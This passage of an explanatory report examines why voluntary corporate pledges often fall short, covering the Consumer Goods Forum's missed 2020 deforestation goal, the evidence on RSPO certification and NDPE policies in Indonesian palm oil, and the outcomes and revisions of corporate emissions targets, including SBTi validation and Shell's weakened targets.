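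By then some companies had admitted failure themselves. Cargill's chief executive, Dave MacLennan, wrote in mid-2019 that the industry was "poised to fall short", as Just Food reported. Nestlé and Procter & Gamble followed in September. Unusually, Nestlé gave numbers, saying it had verified 77% of its key agricultural commodities as deforestation-free at the start of 2019. FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) gives 85% for March 2020. Nestlé expected to pass 90% by the end of 2020 and moved its deadline to the end of 2022.

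### Certification or accountability

In a statement during its Berlin summit, the Consumer Goods Forum (2019) blamed its approach of having each member try to clean up its own supply chain, often by buying certified goods. A supplier could sell clean palm oil to a Forum member while clearing forest for its other customers. "The singular focus on certifications incentivised us all to think small," Ignacio Gavilan, the Forum's sustainability director, said in *Consumer goods sector's 2020 deforestation goal 'impossible' to meet, CDP warns* (Holder, 2019). He also told Reuters that members had underestimated growing demand and lax government regulation of forests.

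The leakage he described is real, but members hadn't finished switching to certified supplies, the approach the Forum now called too narrow. If only three of 22 leading companies bought entirely certified palm oil, the limits of certification cannot explain why the other 19 didn't. Certification was also less developed for beef and soy, so it is unlikely to have held companies back there.

Campaigners blamed a lack of accountability. Brihannala Morgan of the Rainforest Action Network, a US group, described "ten years of inaction, half-measures and greenwashing" (Taylor, *Can global brands avoid 'greenwash' with new forest-saving plan?*, 2020). When the Forum met NGOs in September 2020, one participant argued more specifically that JBS, the Brazilian meatpacker, and others had no appetite for change because they did not expect their customers to punish them for continued clearing (minutes,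 Consumer Goods Forum, *Forest Positive Coalition of Action Stakeholder Engagement Meeting*, 2020). The Forum replied that antitrust law prevented members from jointly agreeing to drop a supplier, but each company could still do so alone.

The critics' explanation accounts for more of the record, but penalties alone would not have been enough. Both terms of p × F in the incentive condition were close to zero, because the resolution attached no penalty to failure and breaches were very hard to detect when companies did not know where their ingredients came from. In 2019 the Rainforest Action Network traced palm oil from a protected Indonesian peat forest to two mills and said the oil was ending up in well-known snack brands. Hershey replied that it did not buy from either mill but had "no way of knowing" whether their oil had reached it through its direct suppliers. Nobody could have enforced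 a fine for using such oil without first being able to trace the oil through the refineries.

### Did the target improve traceability anyway?

Some of the Forum's critics credit it with some progress. Global Canopy wrote that the resolution had driven action by some companies, and Ling Sin Fai Lam of CDP told Supply Chain Dive that it had pushed companies to examine their sourcing. At the 2020 meeting, one NGO participant credited members with enforcing their palm oil policies against suppliers and with a lasting three-quarters fall in deforestation for palm oil, but said they had mostly been unwilling to take similar action against meat suppliers.

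A public deadline may plausibly have helped sustainability managers argue for spending money on supplier maps, but there is little evidence that it did. Nobody recorded how much of their supply members could trace in 2010, and no study compares them with similar companies outside the Forum. Companies also faced other pressures. Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, agreed to map and monitor all its suppliers by satellite after a Greenpeace campaign. The gains were mainly in palm oil, where campaigners had pushed hardest, and were much smaller in cattle and soy.

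### What it cost to miss the target

Members suffered little beyond bad publicity. Campaigners protested in 2019, and in June 2020 a coalition of more than 75 groups renewed its demands in a letter, according to Mighty Earth's *On World Rainforest Day, Global Brands Must Honor Commitment to End Deforestation* (2020). There is no sign that the Forum expelled anyone, or that any member paid a fine or lost a major customer over the missed deadline.

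Admitting a shortfall may even have hurt companies more than staying silent. Nestlé and Procter & Gamble admitted they would fall short and became the subject of the Reuters story. PepsiCo, Mars and Mondelez told Reuters they had no-deforestation pledges but declined to give details of their goals, and Kellogg declined to comment. Companies that expected to miss their targets therefore had a reason to say as little as possible, which is one way targets disappear.

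### The Forest Positive Coalition

In September 2020 the Forum launched a much smaller successor, the Forest Positive Coalition of Action, which began with 17 companies, including Nestlé, Unilever, Walmart and Tesco. NGOs asked whether Forum members would still reach zero net deforestation that year, and when the Coalition would reach it. The Forum replied that companies had made progress and that the Coalition had set no deadline.

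| | 2010 resolution | Forest Positive Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 400, through the board's decision | 17 at launch, 22 in 2025 |
| Goal | Zero net deforestation | Supply chains free of deforestation and of the conversion of other natural land |
| Commodities | Soy, palm oil, beef, paper and pulp | The same, but beef only after the launch |
| Deadline | 2020 | None at launch for the main goal; 2030 for regional projects |
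| Company duties | None specified | A "roadmap" of steps for each commodity |
| Reporting | No common indicators | Shared indicators, which members report themselves |
| Penalty for failure | None | None specified |

The new goal drops the word "net" and also covers savannas such as the Cerrado, so it is stricter on paper. The Coalition also asks suppliers to stop clearing across their whole business, which addresses the leakage that certification had allowed. But it began without beef, although NGOs at the meeting pointed out that cattle were the largest driver of deforestation. The Forum answered that few members bought enough beef to make a difference and that the subject raised other issues, such as animal welfare. It had added beef indicators by 2022.

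The duties have softened over time. In 2020 a Forum director said that each company committed to the roadmap steps by joining. The Consumer Goods Forum's *Forest Positive Coalition Reporting Methodology 2025* (2025) recommends indicators that members adopt voluntarily, and it lets each member decide which commodities matter to its business. Caution about competition law probably explains some of this wording.

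Reporting has improved. The Consumer Goods Forum (2022) announced that members were reporting on 62% of the indicators. The Forum's latest results, in *Forest Positive Coalition publishes 2025 report on deforestation and conversion free supply* (2026), show that 75% of members publicly disclose progress on the main ones. These two percentages may not measure the same thing, and the Forum changed the indicators in between. Members also support 29 regional projects, nearly a quarter of what they hope to support by 2030.

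The Forum also counts how many members fully follow its recommended method for calculating the deforestation-free share of their purchases. The figure is 56% for crude and kernel palm oil, 42% for paper and packaging, and 36% for beef, or about four of the 11 members that consider beef important to their business. A company can fully follow the method and still report a low deforestation-free share. The Forum checks that members' reports are public, but this check doesn't verify that they are true. Its comparison of methods leaves out most palm oil derivatives and the soy in manufacturers' animal products, where tracing is hardest. The Forum gives no overall figure for the Coalition's performance because members calculate their figures differently.

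## Certification and supplier exclusion in palm oil

Forum members that wanted deforestation-free palm oil could rely on two systems. The first is certification of particular estates, in which an auditor checks a palm oil mill and the plantations that supply it against the standard of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which companies and NGOs founded in 2004. The second is a "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policy, in which a trader or buyer sets its own terms for all its suppliers and stops buying from any that break them.

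Certification slowed forest clearing in Indonesia, the largest producer, but mostly on estates with very little forest left. By 2018–2020, plantations had almost stopped clearing forest, whether or not the companies they supplied had "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies.

### How the RSPO certifies palm oil

From November 2005 the RSPO barred certified growers from clearing primary forest or land of "high conservation value", such as the habitat of endangered species. Growers could still clear forest that loggers had already damaged, and could plant on some peat. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues attribute this leniency to a 2013 compromise between companies and campaigners (*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, 2017). In late 2018 the RSPO extended protection to "high carbon stock" forest, which includes much regrowing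 forest, and banned new planting on peat. It also made certified mills responsible for checking that the fruit they buy from outside growers is legal.

The grower chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that refuses certification risks losing the client. The RSPO's main safeguard is a separate body that accredits auditors and can suspend them. Audit reports are public and show plantation boundaries, which is more than most Indonesian growers disclose. But when Carlson and colleagues wrote, growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the conservation areas inside their plantations, so anyone with satellite images could see clearing on a certified estate but could not tell whether it broke the rules.

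Buyers can choose among four kinds of certified supply:

| Supply model | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Oil from a single certified mill, separate from all other oil |
| Segregated | A mixture of oil from several certified mills |
| Mass balance | A mixture of certified and ordinary oil, in which the seller labels only as much as it bought from certified mills |
| Credits | Ordinary oil, plus a credit for each tonne that a certified grower produced elsewhere |

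A company that buys credits helps pay certified growers, but the oil in its products may still come from newly cleared land, so "100% certified" doesn't mean deforestation-free.

Anyone can complain to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) about a member, and a complaints panel can suspend the member's certificates. In April 2015 Aidenvironment, a Dutch research group, complained that subsidiaries of IOI, a large Malaysian palm oil company, had cleared forest and planted on peat in West Kalimantan, on the Indonesian side of Borneo. The panel suspended IOI's certificates almost a year later, and Unilever, Mars and Kellogg soon said they would stop buying from the company. IOI sued the RSPO in May 2016, dropped the case in June and got its certificates back in August after submitting a plan to repair the damage, though some buyers stayed away for longer. Much of the penalty came from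 IOI's customers, who acted on the panel's public finding because they had their own "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies to defend.

### How traders exclude suppliers

In December 2013 Wilmar promised to apply a "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policy to its own plantations and all its suppliers. Most of the other large groups made similar pledges in 2013 and 2014, according to *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026). By 2020 companies with such pledges controlled about 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes in the Indonesian Palm Oil Sector* counts almost 300 companies with commitments on buying palm oil.

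Refiners are a convenient place to apply pressure because there are so few of them. Stigler and colleagues mapped 2,644 Indonesian concessions (areas that the state licenses to plantation companies), which sell fruit to 1,222 mills, which in turn sell oil to refineries belonging to only 32 company groups. A refiner typically enforces its policy as follows:

1. It publishes a list of the mills it buys from.
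2. Its analysts, or a campaign group, compare satellite alerts with concession maps to find clearing after a cut-off date, often December 2015.
3. They trace the concession to an owner, and the refiner enters the case in a public grievance log with the allegation, the supplier's reply and the current status.
4. The refiner asks the supplier to stop clearing. If the supplier refuses, the refiner suspends purchases, ideally from the owner's whole corporate group.
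5. It readmits the supplier once the supplier has stopped clearing, adopted an NDPE policy and agreed to restore or compensate for the lost forest.

This resembles the soy moratorium, but the soy traders shared one map, one list of blocked farms and one outside audit. Each palm oil refiner keeps its own log and decides for itself when to suspend a supplier, so a grower that loses one customer can look for another. Changing customers seems fairly easy, since the average mill sold to 2.2 refining companies a year and a link between a refiner and a mill had only a 47% chance of lasting into the next year.

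### What certification achieved

Certified plantations are older than uncertified ones, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. In 2000, forest covered 12% of the land in plantations that later gained certificates and 36% in the rest. Carlson and colleagues therefore matched certified plantations with uncertified ones in the same region that had similar propensity scores, which use traits such as past clearing to estimate how likely an owner was to certify a plantation. They then compared how deforestation changed after the owner announced its intention to certify, allowing for lasting differences between plantations and for events such as droughts that affected all of them in a given year.

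Certification cut the annual deforestation rate by an estimated one-third, from 9.8% to 6.6%. But it saved only about 21 km² of forest by 2015, when certified plantations held 330 km², less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations. The effect was clear in Kalimantan but statistically indistinguishable from zero in Sumatra, where certified estates had even less forest to lose. It also disappeared when the definition of forest included more open woodland.

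By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38% for uncertified ones. About 97% of the loss on certified plantations came before their owners announced that they would seek certification. Some owners may have cleared early because they knew the rules would soon stop them. To test this, Carlson and colleagues matched plantations only on data up to 2003, the year before the RSPO began. Four to eight years before certification, plantations that were later certified had 36% more clearing than their matches. Afterwards they had 20% less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If owners did clear early to qualify, the 33% figure overstates what certification did for forests.

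Part of this pattern has a more innocent explanation. The RSPO certifies a plantation only if it has a working mill, and a mill needs a large planted area to supply it. Members also tend to certify their oldest estates first, so more forested land may be certified later. Indonesian regulations also require companies to use all the arable land they lease, including forest, so a grower that wants both a certificate and a secure lease has a good reason to avoid forested land altogether.

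Kimberly Carlson told Mongabay in 2017 that the then-current RSPO standard was not sufficient for zero-deforestation commitments, but she did not want buyers to abandon the RSPO (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*). The text of the 2018 standard addresses much of her criticism, but these results cannot show whether it has worked, because the data end in 2015.

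### Effects outside certified estates

Certification might also push clearing onto neighbouring land. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, tracked forested points on a two-kilometre grid across Kalimantan from 2004 to 2016. They measured how much of the nearby mill capacity and of each company's land was certified each year. They then simulated how much forest would have remained if nobody had sought certification.

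| Effect of certification by 2016 | Forest saved (middle estimate) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| On certified land | 28 km² | 19 to 37 km² |
| Elsewhere, in the state forest zone | 49 km² | 7 to 141 km² |
| Elsewhere, outside the state forest zone | −46 km² | −72 to −18 km² |

Growing oil palm in Indonesia's state forest zone is largely illegal. Heilmayr and colleagues suspect that certified mills asked outside growers to prove that their fruit was legal, and that some small farmers responded by clearing forest on land zoned for agriculture instead. This shift is leakage, but it also brought farmers closer to compliance with Indonesian law. The decrease in clearing in the state forest zone and the increase on agricultural land nearly cancelled out. Even the study's highest estimate of the total benefit was less than 2% of the 14,432 km² of forest that Kalimantan's oil palm concessions lost after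 certification began in 2009.

The evidence on fire and peat is weaker. The RSPO almost always bans burning to clear land. Cattau, Marlier and DeFries (2016), in *Effectiveness of Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) for reducing fires*, compared 28 certified concessions with 25 uncertified ones from 2012 to 2015. Certified concessions had fewer fires in wet years away from peat, but not in dry years or on peat, the conditions in which the danger is greatest. Only four of the certified concessions were on peat, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit there. Carlson and colleagues also found fewer fires on certified plantations, but the gap had opened years before certification, so they did not attribute it to the RSPO. They also found no effect on the clearing of peat forest, but that sample was small too.

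### Did NDPE policies reduce deforestation?

In 2022, the supply-chain research group Trase found that exporters with zero-deforestation pledges had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne of oil than their competitors. Robert Heilmayr, who led the work, called this the "first clear evidence" of a link between pledges and lower deforestation risk in palm oil, according to SEI's *Zero palm oil deforestation*. But a comparison between exporters cannot show whether the pledges caused the difference, since exporters with pledges may have had lower risk before they made them.

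Heilmayr is also one of the researchers behind the 2026 study by Stigler and colleagues, which compared changes over time. They gave each concession the pledge status of the companies that owned the mills it supplied. They then compared deforestation before the pledges with deforestation once all the pledging companies were applying them:

| Owner of the mill | Annual deforestation, 2001–2012 | Annual deforestation, 2018–2020 | Change |
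|---|---|---|---|
| Has a zero-deforestation pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 points |
| Has no such pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 points |

Companies with pledges largely kept them, although their concessions still lost about 7,000 hectares of forest in those three years. Deforestation fell just as steeply where there was no pledge. "This implies that these companies aren't unique," Heilmayr said in UC Santa Barbara's *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges*. The estimated effect of the pledges was a reduction of 0.12 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

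However, the study was unlikely to detect an effect. By the end, concessions without a pledge were clearing only 0.62% a year, so even if the companies with pledges had stopped clearing altogether, the estimated effect would have been about 0.6 points, less than the study's standard error of 0.67. The study is therefore good evidence that the pledges don't explain the large fall since 2012, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect.

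The main result also reflects a company's control over mills it owns, not its power to exclude suppliers. When Stigler and colleagues classified concessions by the refiner that bought the oil, they again found no significant effect. But that comparison included only 27 concessions without a pledge, and the two groups had followed different trends before the pledges, so it provides little evidence on whether exclusion works.

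NDPE policies may also have influenced growers they didn't cover, just as Responsible Care may have changed how non-members behaved. A grower with no NDPE customer might avoid clearing forest now so that it could sell to one later. The comparison would then understate the policies' effect. Stigler and colleagues reran the analysis with comparison groups less exposed to this problem, and the results either agreed with the main finding or were inconclusive.

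### Why clearing fell, and why it has crept back

TheTreeMap, a mapping company, produces the most widely used figures on forest clearing for industrial oil palm in Indonesia. These figures show that clearing fell from 224,100 hectares in 2012 to 15,540 in 2021, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Indonesian deforestation and palm oil plantation expansion slows down*. *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation* (Benedict and Heilmayr, 2024) reports a slight increase in 2022, the first after nearly a decade of decline. *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*, on the company's Nusantara Atlas website, reports 30,956 hectares for 2024 and 31,073 for 2025. Clearing in 2025 was therefore about twice its 2021 low but still 86% below the 2012 figure.

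Trase's annual series uses the same data, so it isn't an independent check. Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil* reports higher figures from the Indonesian NGO Auriga, with a peak of 314,937 hectares in 2012 and less than 100,000 a year from 2016. Both sets of figures show that clearing fell steeply after 2012.

Palm oil prices explain part of the fall in forest clearing. Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion*, found that plantations grew faster when prices were high, and prices were low from 2018 to 2020. But prices cannot explain all of the fall, because companies cleared 93% less forest in 2021 than in 2012, although palm oil cost about $1,000 a tonne in both years. Growers may need time to restart after a long pause, and the later increase in clearing fits a delayed response to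 higher prices. That increase has been far too small to restore the old rate of clearing.

Government policy is another possible explanation for the fall in forest clearing. Indonesia stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016, and froze all new oil palm permits from 2018 to 2021. In January 2022 it cancelled the permits of 137 palm oil companies. But critics have found loopholes and poor enforcement, and Stigler and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether the 2011 moratorium significantly reduced forest loss. They also measured the fall inside concessions that companies already held, which a ban on new concessions cannot directly explain.

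Many of those concessions had run out of forest. By 2012, forest covered only 11% of the average concession with a pledge and 10% of the average one without. This explains why clearing slowed in both groups at the same time, and the ban on new concessions would have made the shortage worse by keeping companies out of fresh forest. All three causes probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did. Stigler and colleagues suggest that NDPE policies could still matter more if prices rise or the government relaxes its rules, because their study covers a period when growers had little reason to clear forest.

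Growers have since turned to areas with more forest. In Indonesian Papua, clearing for oil palm doubled to 7,333 hectares in 2025, the most since 2018, while it fell in Kalimantan and Sumatra. Peatland conversion fell by 35% nationally, to 7,593 hectares. Fire is a growing concern. About 1.9 million hectares burned across Indonesia between January and September 2026, although that total covers all kinds of land.

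### Who still clears forest

A grower can avoid NDPE policies by selling to companies without them, or by sending fruit through someone else's mill. First Borneo Group, which cleared the second-largest area in 2025 (2,940 hectares), owns no mill in West Kalimantan and relies on other companies' mills up to 150 km away. Refiners often assume that a mill's fruit comes from within 50 km, so they could easily miss these plantations. Smaller traders with weaker policies have also gained market share. The four largest exporters' share fell from 68% in 2015 to 59% in 2020, according to Global Canopy's *Deforestation for palm oil exports falls in Indonesia*.

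Hidden ownership makes it hard to suspend a whole corporate group. Nusantara Atlas attributes 9,355 hectares of clearing in 2025, or 30% of the national total, to companies linked to the Fangiono family. The family also owns First Resources, a Singapore-based producer that sells RSPO-certified oil. The link matters because RSPO rules restrict forest clearing on members' uncertified plantations too. NGOs complained to the RSPO in 2021 that First Resources had not disclosed its ties to the other companies. In 2025 the RSPO's secretariat dismissed the complaint, ruling that First Resources had not broken the RSPO's membership rules. The NGOs said the ruling set "a dangerous precedent" because a family could sell certified oil through one company while clearing forest through another.

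Some of the clearing is on members' own land. SIPEF, an RSPO member, converted 109 hectares of peat inside a certified concession in 2025, although independent assessors had at first marked the area off limits. The company said its ban on new peat planting applies only to new developments and that it had planted this land before. Nusantara Atlas's older satellite images show about 30 hectares of clearing in 2013 and a fire in 2015, but no established plantation across most of the site.

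NDPE policies have barely reached small farmers, who often sell through middlemen. Chandra, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders*, surveyed 1,541 farm households and interviewed 53 people along the supply chain. Few farmers knew about the policies, and almost none received training on them or a better price for complying. Deforestation was similarly low in villages that supplied companies with pledges and in those that did not.

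## Emissions targets that companies set for themselves

A company that promises to cut its own greenhouse gas emissions usually chooses the target, measures the emissions and reports the result itself, whereas a palm oil grower has to meet terms set by a refiner. Of 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020, about three in five said they had met them, and nearly a third stopped reporting on them before the deadline. The few that reported missing their targets faced no measurable consequences on average. Companies often change their targets early, and they weaken them more often than they strengthen them.

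### What a target covers

Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes", shown here for an imaginary supermarket chain:

| Scope | Source of the emissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Things the company owns or controls | Diesel in its delivery lorries |
| 2 | Electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys | Power stations that supply its fridges |
| 3 | Suppliers, transport by others and customers' use of its products | Methane from the cattle that supply its beef |

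Scope 3 emissions are the hardest to measure, and many companies leave them out of their targets. *Emission Impossible*, a report by the US business research group The Conference Board, found that 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose scope 3 emissions but only 33% have an explicit target for cutting them.

Companies can count scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local power grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for renewable electricity it buys through contracts or certificates, even if its buildings draw the same mix of power as their neighbours. Between 2021 and 2025, the median scope 2 emissions of S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% under the location-based method and 59% under the market-based method.

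An *absolute* target limits total emissions, while an *intensity* target limits emissions per unit of output or sales. Suppose a steelmaker emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to make 5 million tonnes of steel. If it cuts emissions per tonne by 25% but raises production to 8 million tonnes, it meets a 25% intensity target even though its total emissions rise to 12 million tonnes.

Both kinds of target measure the cut from a base year. If a company's emissions fell from 120 to 100 units before it made its pledge, it can choose the year they were at 120 as its base and report a 17% cut on the day it announces the target.

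A company can also buy offsets, which are credits for emissions that someone else has avoided or removed from the air, for example by planting trees. Offsets matter most for net-zero targets, under which a company cuts its emissions and balances the rest with removals. The target year is often 2050, after the current managers will have retired, so an interim target for 2030 or 2035 is the part that outsiders can check soon. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) found that more than a quarter of the companies they assessed planned to use removals, but only 4% had set a separate target for them.

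### What became of the 2020 targets

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed corporate emissions targets to their 2020 deadline. They used the non-profit CDP's annual survey, in which companies report any active emissions targets, what each target covers and how much of it they have completed. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's base-year emissions in scope 1 or scope 2. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

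The researchers counted a target as met if the company's last entry showed 100% progress or the status "achieved". They counted it as missed if the company still listed it in the 2021 survey, which covers 2020, but reported less than 100% progress. They counted it as having disappeared if the company kept answering the survey but stopped listing the target before 2021 without having met it.

| | Met | Missed | Disappeared |
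|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (60.8%) | 88 (8.5%) | 320 (30.7%) |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Received media coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

For the disappeared companies that had absolute targets, Jiang and colleagues could compare 2020 emissions with the abandoned goal, and they found that 63.2% would have missed it. Nobody can check from the survey whether the same share held for all 320 disappeared companies. If it did, about 290 companies in the whole sample would have fallen short, or 28% instead of 8.5%.

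More than a third of the companies with absolute targets would still have met them. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some companies quietly dropped a target because they expected to miss it, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious target that had a later date. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

Companies most often went silent about their targets where missing them would probably have been awkward. Only two energy companies reported a missed target, but about 39% of companies in that sector had targets that disappeared. In the study's country figures, targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, though the two groups of countries differ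 in many other ways.

The study may understate how often targets disappear, because it counts a company that met one target and dropped another as having met its targets, and it excludes companies that left the CDP survey. It may also overstate this, because the researchers read sustainability reports only for companies with missed targets, and some of the 320 may have disclosed the outcome in their own reports.

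### Rewards for announcing, no penalty for missing

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that told CDP they had missed a target. Of these companies, 26 acknowledged the miss in their reports, but only 16 said so outright. Readers of the other ten reports had to compare the target with the result themselves. The media reported misses by three companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), all of which had acknowledged them in their own reports.

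Jiang and colleagues then tested whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. They found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes when CDP released the data to investors in October 2021, when the companies published their sustainability reports, or when news articles appeared. Compared with companies that had met their targets, those that missed did not go on to face more environmental proposals from shareholders, more hostile news coverage or lower environmental scores from two agencies that rate companies for investors. The one exception was MSCI, one of the two agencies, which gave significantly lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

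This does not prove that companies go unpunished for missing a target. Only 88 companies missed theirs, so a modest penalty could be hard to detect, and the comparison ended in 2021, within months of the results becoming public. FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be counterexamples. Around the time that news headlines reported their missed targets, their shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% more than the market's movements would predict, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news could explain the two falls, which were measured over nearly two weeks, but they are consistent with companies being penalized when people notice a missed target.

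Companies benefited more clearly from announcing a target. The tone of their media coverage and their scores from both rating agencies improved significantly afterwards, although share prices did not react to announcements either. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies and the outcomes of 51.

A better rating on the day of the announcement gives a company a reason to set a target. The company gets it whether or not it later cuts its emissions, so it does not count as a reward for keeping the promise (M in the incentive condition). The expected penalty for missing the target, p × F, was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They read this as a possible sign that companies had noticed the lack of consequences, though late adopters may be the companies that find cuts hardest.

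The penalty was also misdirected because, as with Nestlé and Procter & Gamble over deforestation, the press covered companies that admitted missing their emissions targets and ignored those that said nothing.

### Why so many companies met their targets

Although missing a target had few consequences, 633 companies met theirs. One likely reason is that many targets were easy. Companies chose their own numbers, saving energy often saves money, and power grids in many countries were becoming cleaner anyway. The pandemic also reduced activity in many industries in the deadline year.

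In the study, companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them, so excessive ambition does not explain the failures. Companies that missed their targets had also cut their emissions less than those that met them, which suggests that the self-reported outcomes are informative. Neither result shows that the typical target was demanding. The companies in the sample were also larger and had better environmental records than others that answered CDP's survey, so ordinary companies may have missed their targets more often.

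CDP's survey data also have substantial gaps, especially in recent years. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues found these in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* by comparing the survey with targets they had collected from companies' own documents. They also show that corporate targets often mirror goals that governments have already set, so a company might meet its target because a carbon tax or subsidy reduced its emissions. A company's reported emissions can also fall because it sold a factory.

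Comparing companies' emissions before and after they set a target would give better evidence. Klement's *About those net zero targets* describes a 2026 study by Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter of roughly 2,000 large companies. Three years after a company adopted a net-zero target, its emissions were about 15% lower on average. The reduction was not statistically significant, so the targets may have helped, but the data do not yet show that they did.

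### Outside approval for targets

The main outside check on the ambition of companies' targets is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity whose partners include CDP and the UN Global Compact (SBTi, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document*, 2026). For a fee, a subsidiary of the charity checks a company's proposed target against a standard based on the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 at the latest. Approved targets are called "validated". By the end of 2025, SBTi had validated near-term targets for 9,764 companies, 40% more than a year earlier, and net-zero targets for 2,325 (SBTi, 2026).

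Companies could also register a commitment to set a target, and then had 24 months to submit one. Trellis' *4 surprising charts about climate targets from the world's 500 largest companies* reports that the SBTi removed 239 companies from its public dashboard in 2024 for missing that deadline. Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble were among those that lost a commitment, according to Stone's *'Commitment removed'*.

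Few voluntary schemes have removed so many well-known companies at once. These companies lost their listing because they failed to get a target approved in time, so their removal does not show whether their emissions had risen or fallen. At the end of 2025, another 2,589 companies had made a commitment but had no validated target.

Validation likewise shows that a company has promised enough, but not that it has done enough. The SBTi tried to narrow this gap in version 2.0 of its net-zero standard, published in June 2026. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, calls it a move from ambition to implementation. According to BDO's *SBTi releases final Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, it gives more weight to how companies deliver and track their targets, but takes a "best-efforts" approach that allows for factors beyond a company's control.

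The NewClimate Institute, a German research group that often criticises corporate climate claims, warns in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) that the new standard gives companies so much flexibility that an SBTi validation may no longer distinguish an ambitious target from one that meets only the most basic requirements. It also regrets that the SBTi did not require companies to move to hourly matching, in which they match their electricity use in each hour with clean power from the same hour. That requirement would have closed much of the gap between the two ways of counting scope 2 emissions.

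No one will be able to judge the new version by its results for some years. ESG Dive reports that existing targets stay valid until their current cycle ends, and the SBTi recommends that companies with commitments or renewals due in 2026 or 2027 keep using version 1.3.

### Progress towards 2030 and net zero

Companies have generally kept their net-zero targets despite political hostility to climate policy in the US. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counts 1,246 large listed companies with such targets, or 64% of those it follows, almost the same number as in 2025. The share of these companies with a plan for reaching the target rose from 69% to 78%. Only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target, up from 7%.

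The total doesn't show changes to the targets themselves. Net Zero Tracker examined the 50 largest listed companies and found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes came after the start of 2024, particularly at oil and gas companies and at financial institutions, some of which also left climate alliances. A company might keep its net-zero date but delay a milestone, cover fewer of its emissions or start calling a commitment an aspiration.

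Emissions data from large US companies are not encouraging either. The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets had flat or rising scope 1 emissions since 2021. The figure was 40% for scope 2 and 62% for scope 3. Emissions in 2021 are hard to improve on because the pandemic was still holding down activity in some industries. Even so, only 24% of the sustainability executives that The Conference Board polled were fully confident of meeting their companies' goals, and 55% named cost or competition for capital as a likely reason to delay or adjust them.

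The NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, have graded the climate plans of a few very large companies. Their 2024 assessment of 51 companies found a median planned emissions cut of about 30% by 2030, according to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed*. The two groups say that holding warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of at least 43%. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) reports that none of the 20 technology, fashion, food and car companies they assessed in 2025 reached even the middle grade. The grades are based on the design of the plans as well as results, and they reflect the views of two organisations that want stricter regulation.

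The widest evidence on revisions comes from a Harvard database of targets at listed US companies between 2000 and 2024. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that 83% of companies that announced an emissions-reduction target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it the same, for instance because the company changed only the deadline or the emissions covered.

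A 2025 review by the accounting firm PwC seems to conflict with the Harvard figure because the two measure different things. Straub and colleagues cite the review as finding that nearly 85% of companies had maintained or strengthened their targets. It relied on what companies told CDP, and they may be slow to report that they have dropped a target. The Harvard figure counts any change over the life of a target, including neutral ones.

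### An oil company and a technology company

Straub and colleagues name three oil companies, Shell, BP and Equinor, as having weakened their near-term targets. Shell had promised to cut the carbon intensity of the energy products it sells by 20% between 2016 and 2030. In March 2024 it changed this to 15–20% and dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035, but kept its goal of net zero by 2050. It also added an ambition to reduce emissions from customers' use of its oil products.

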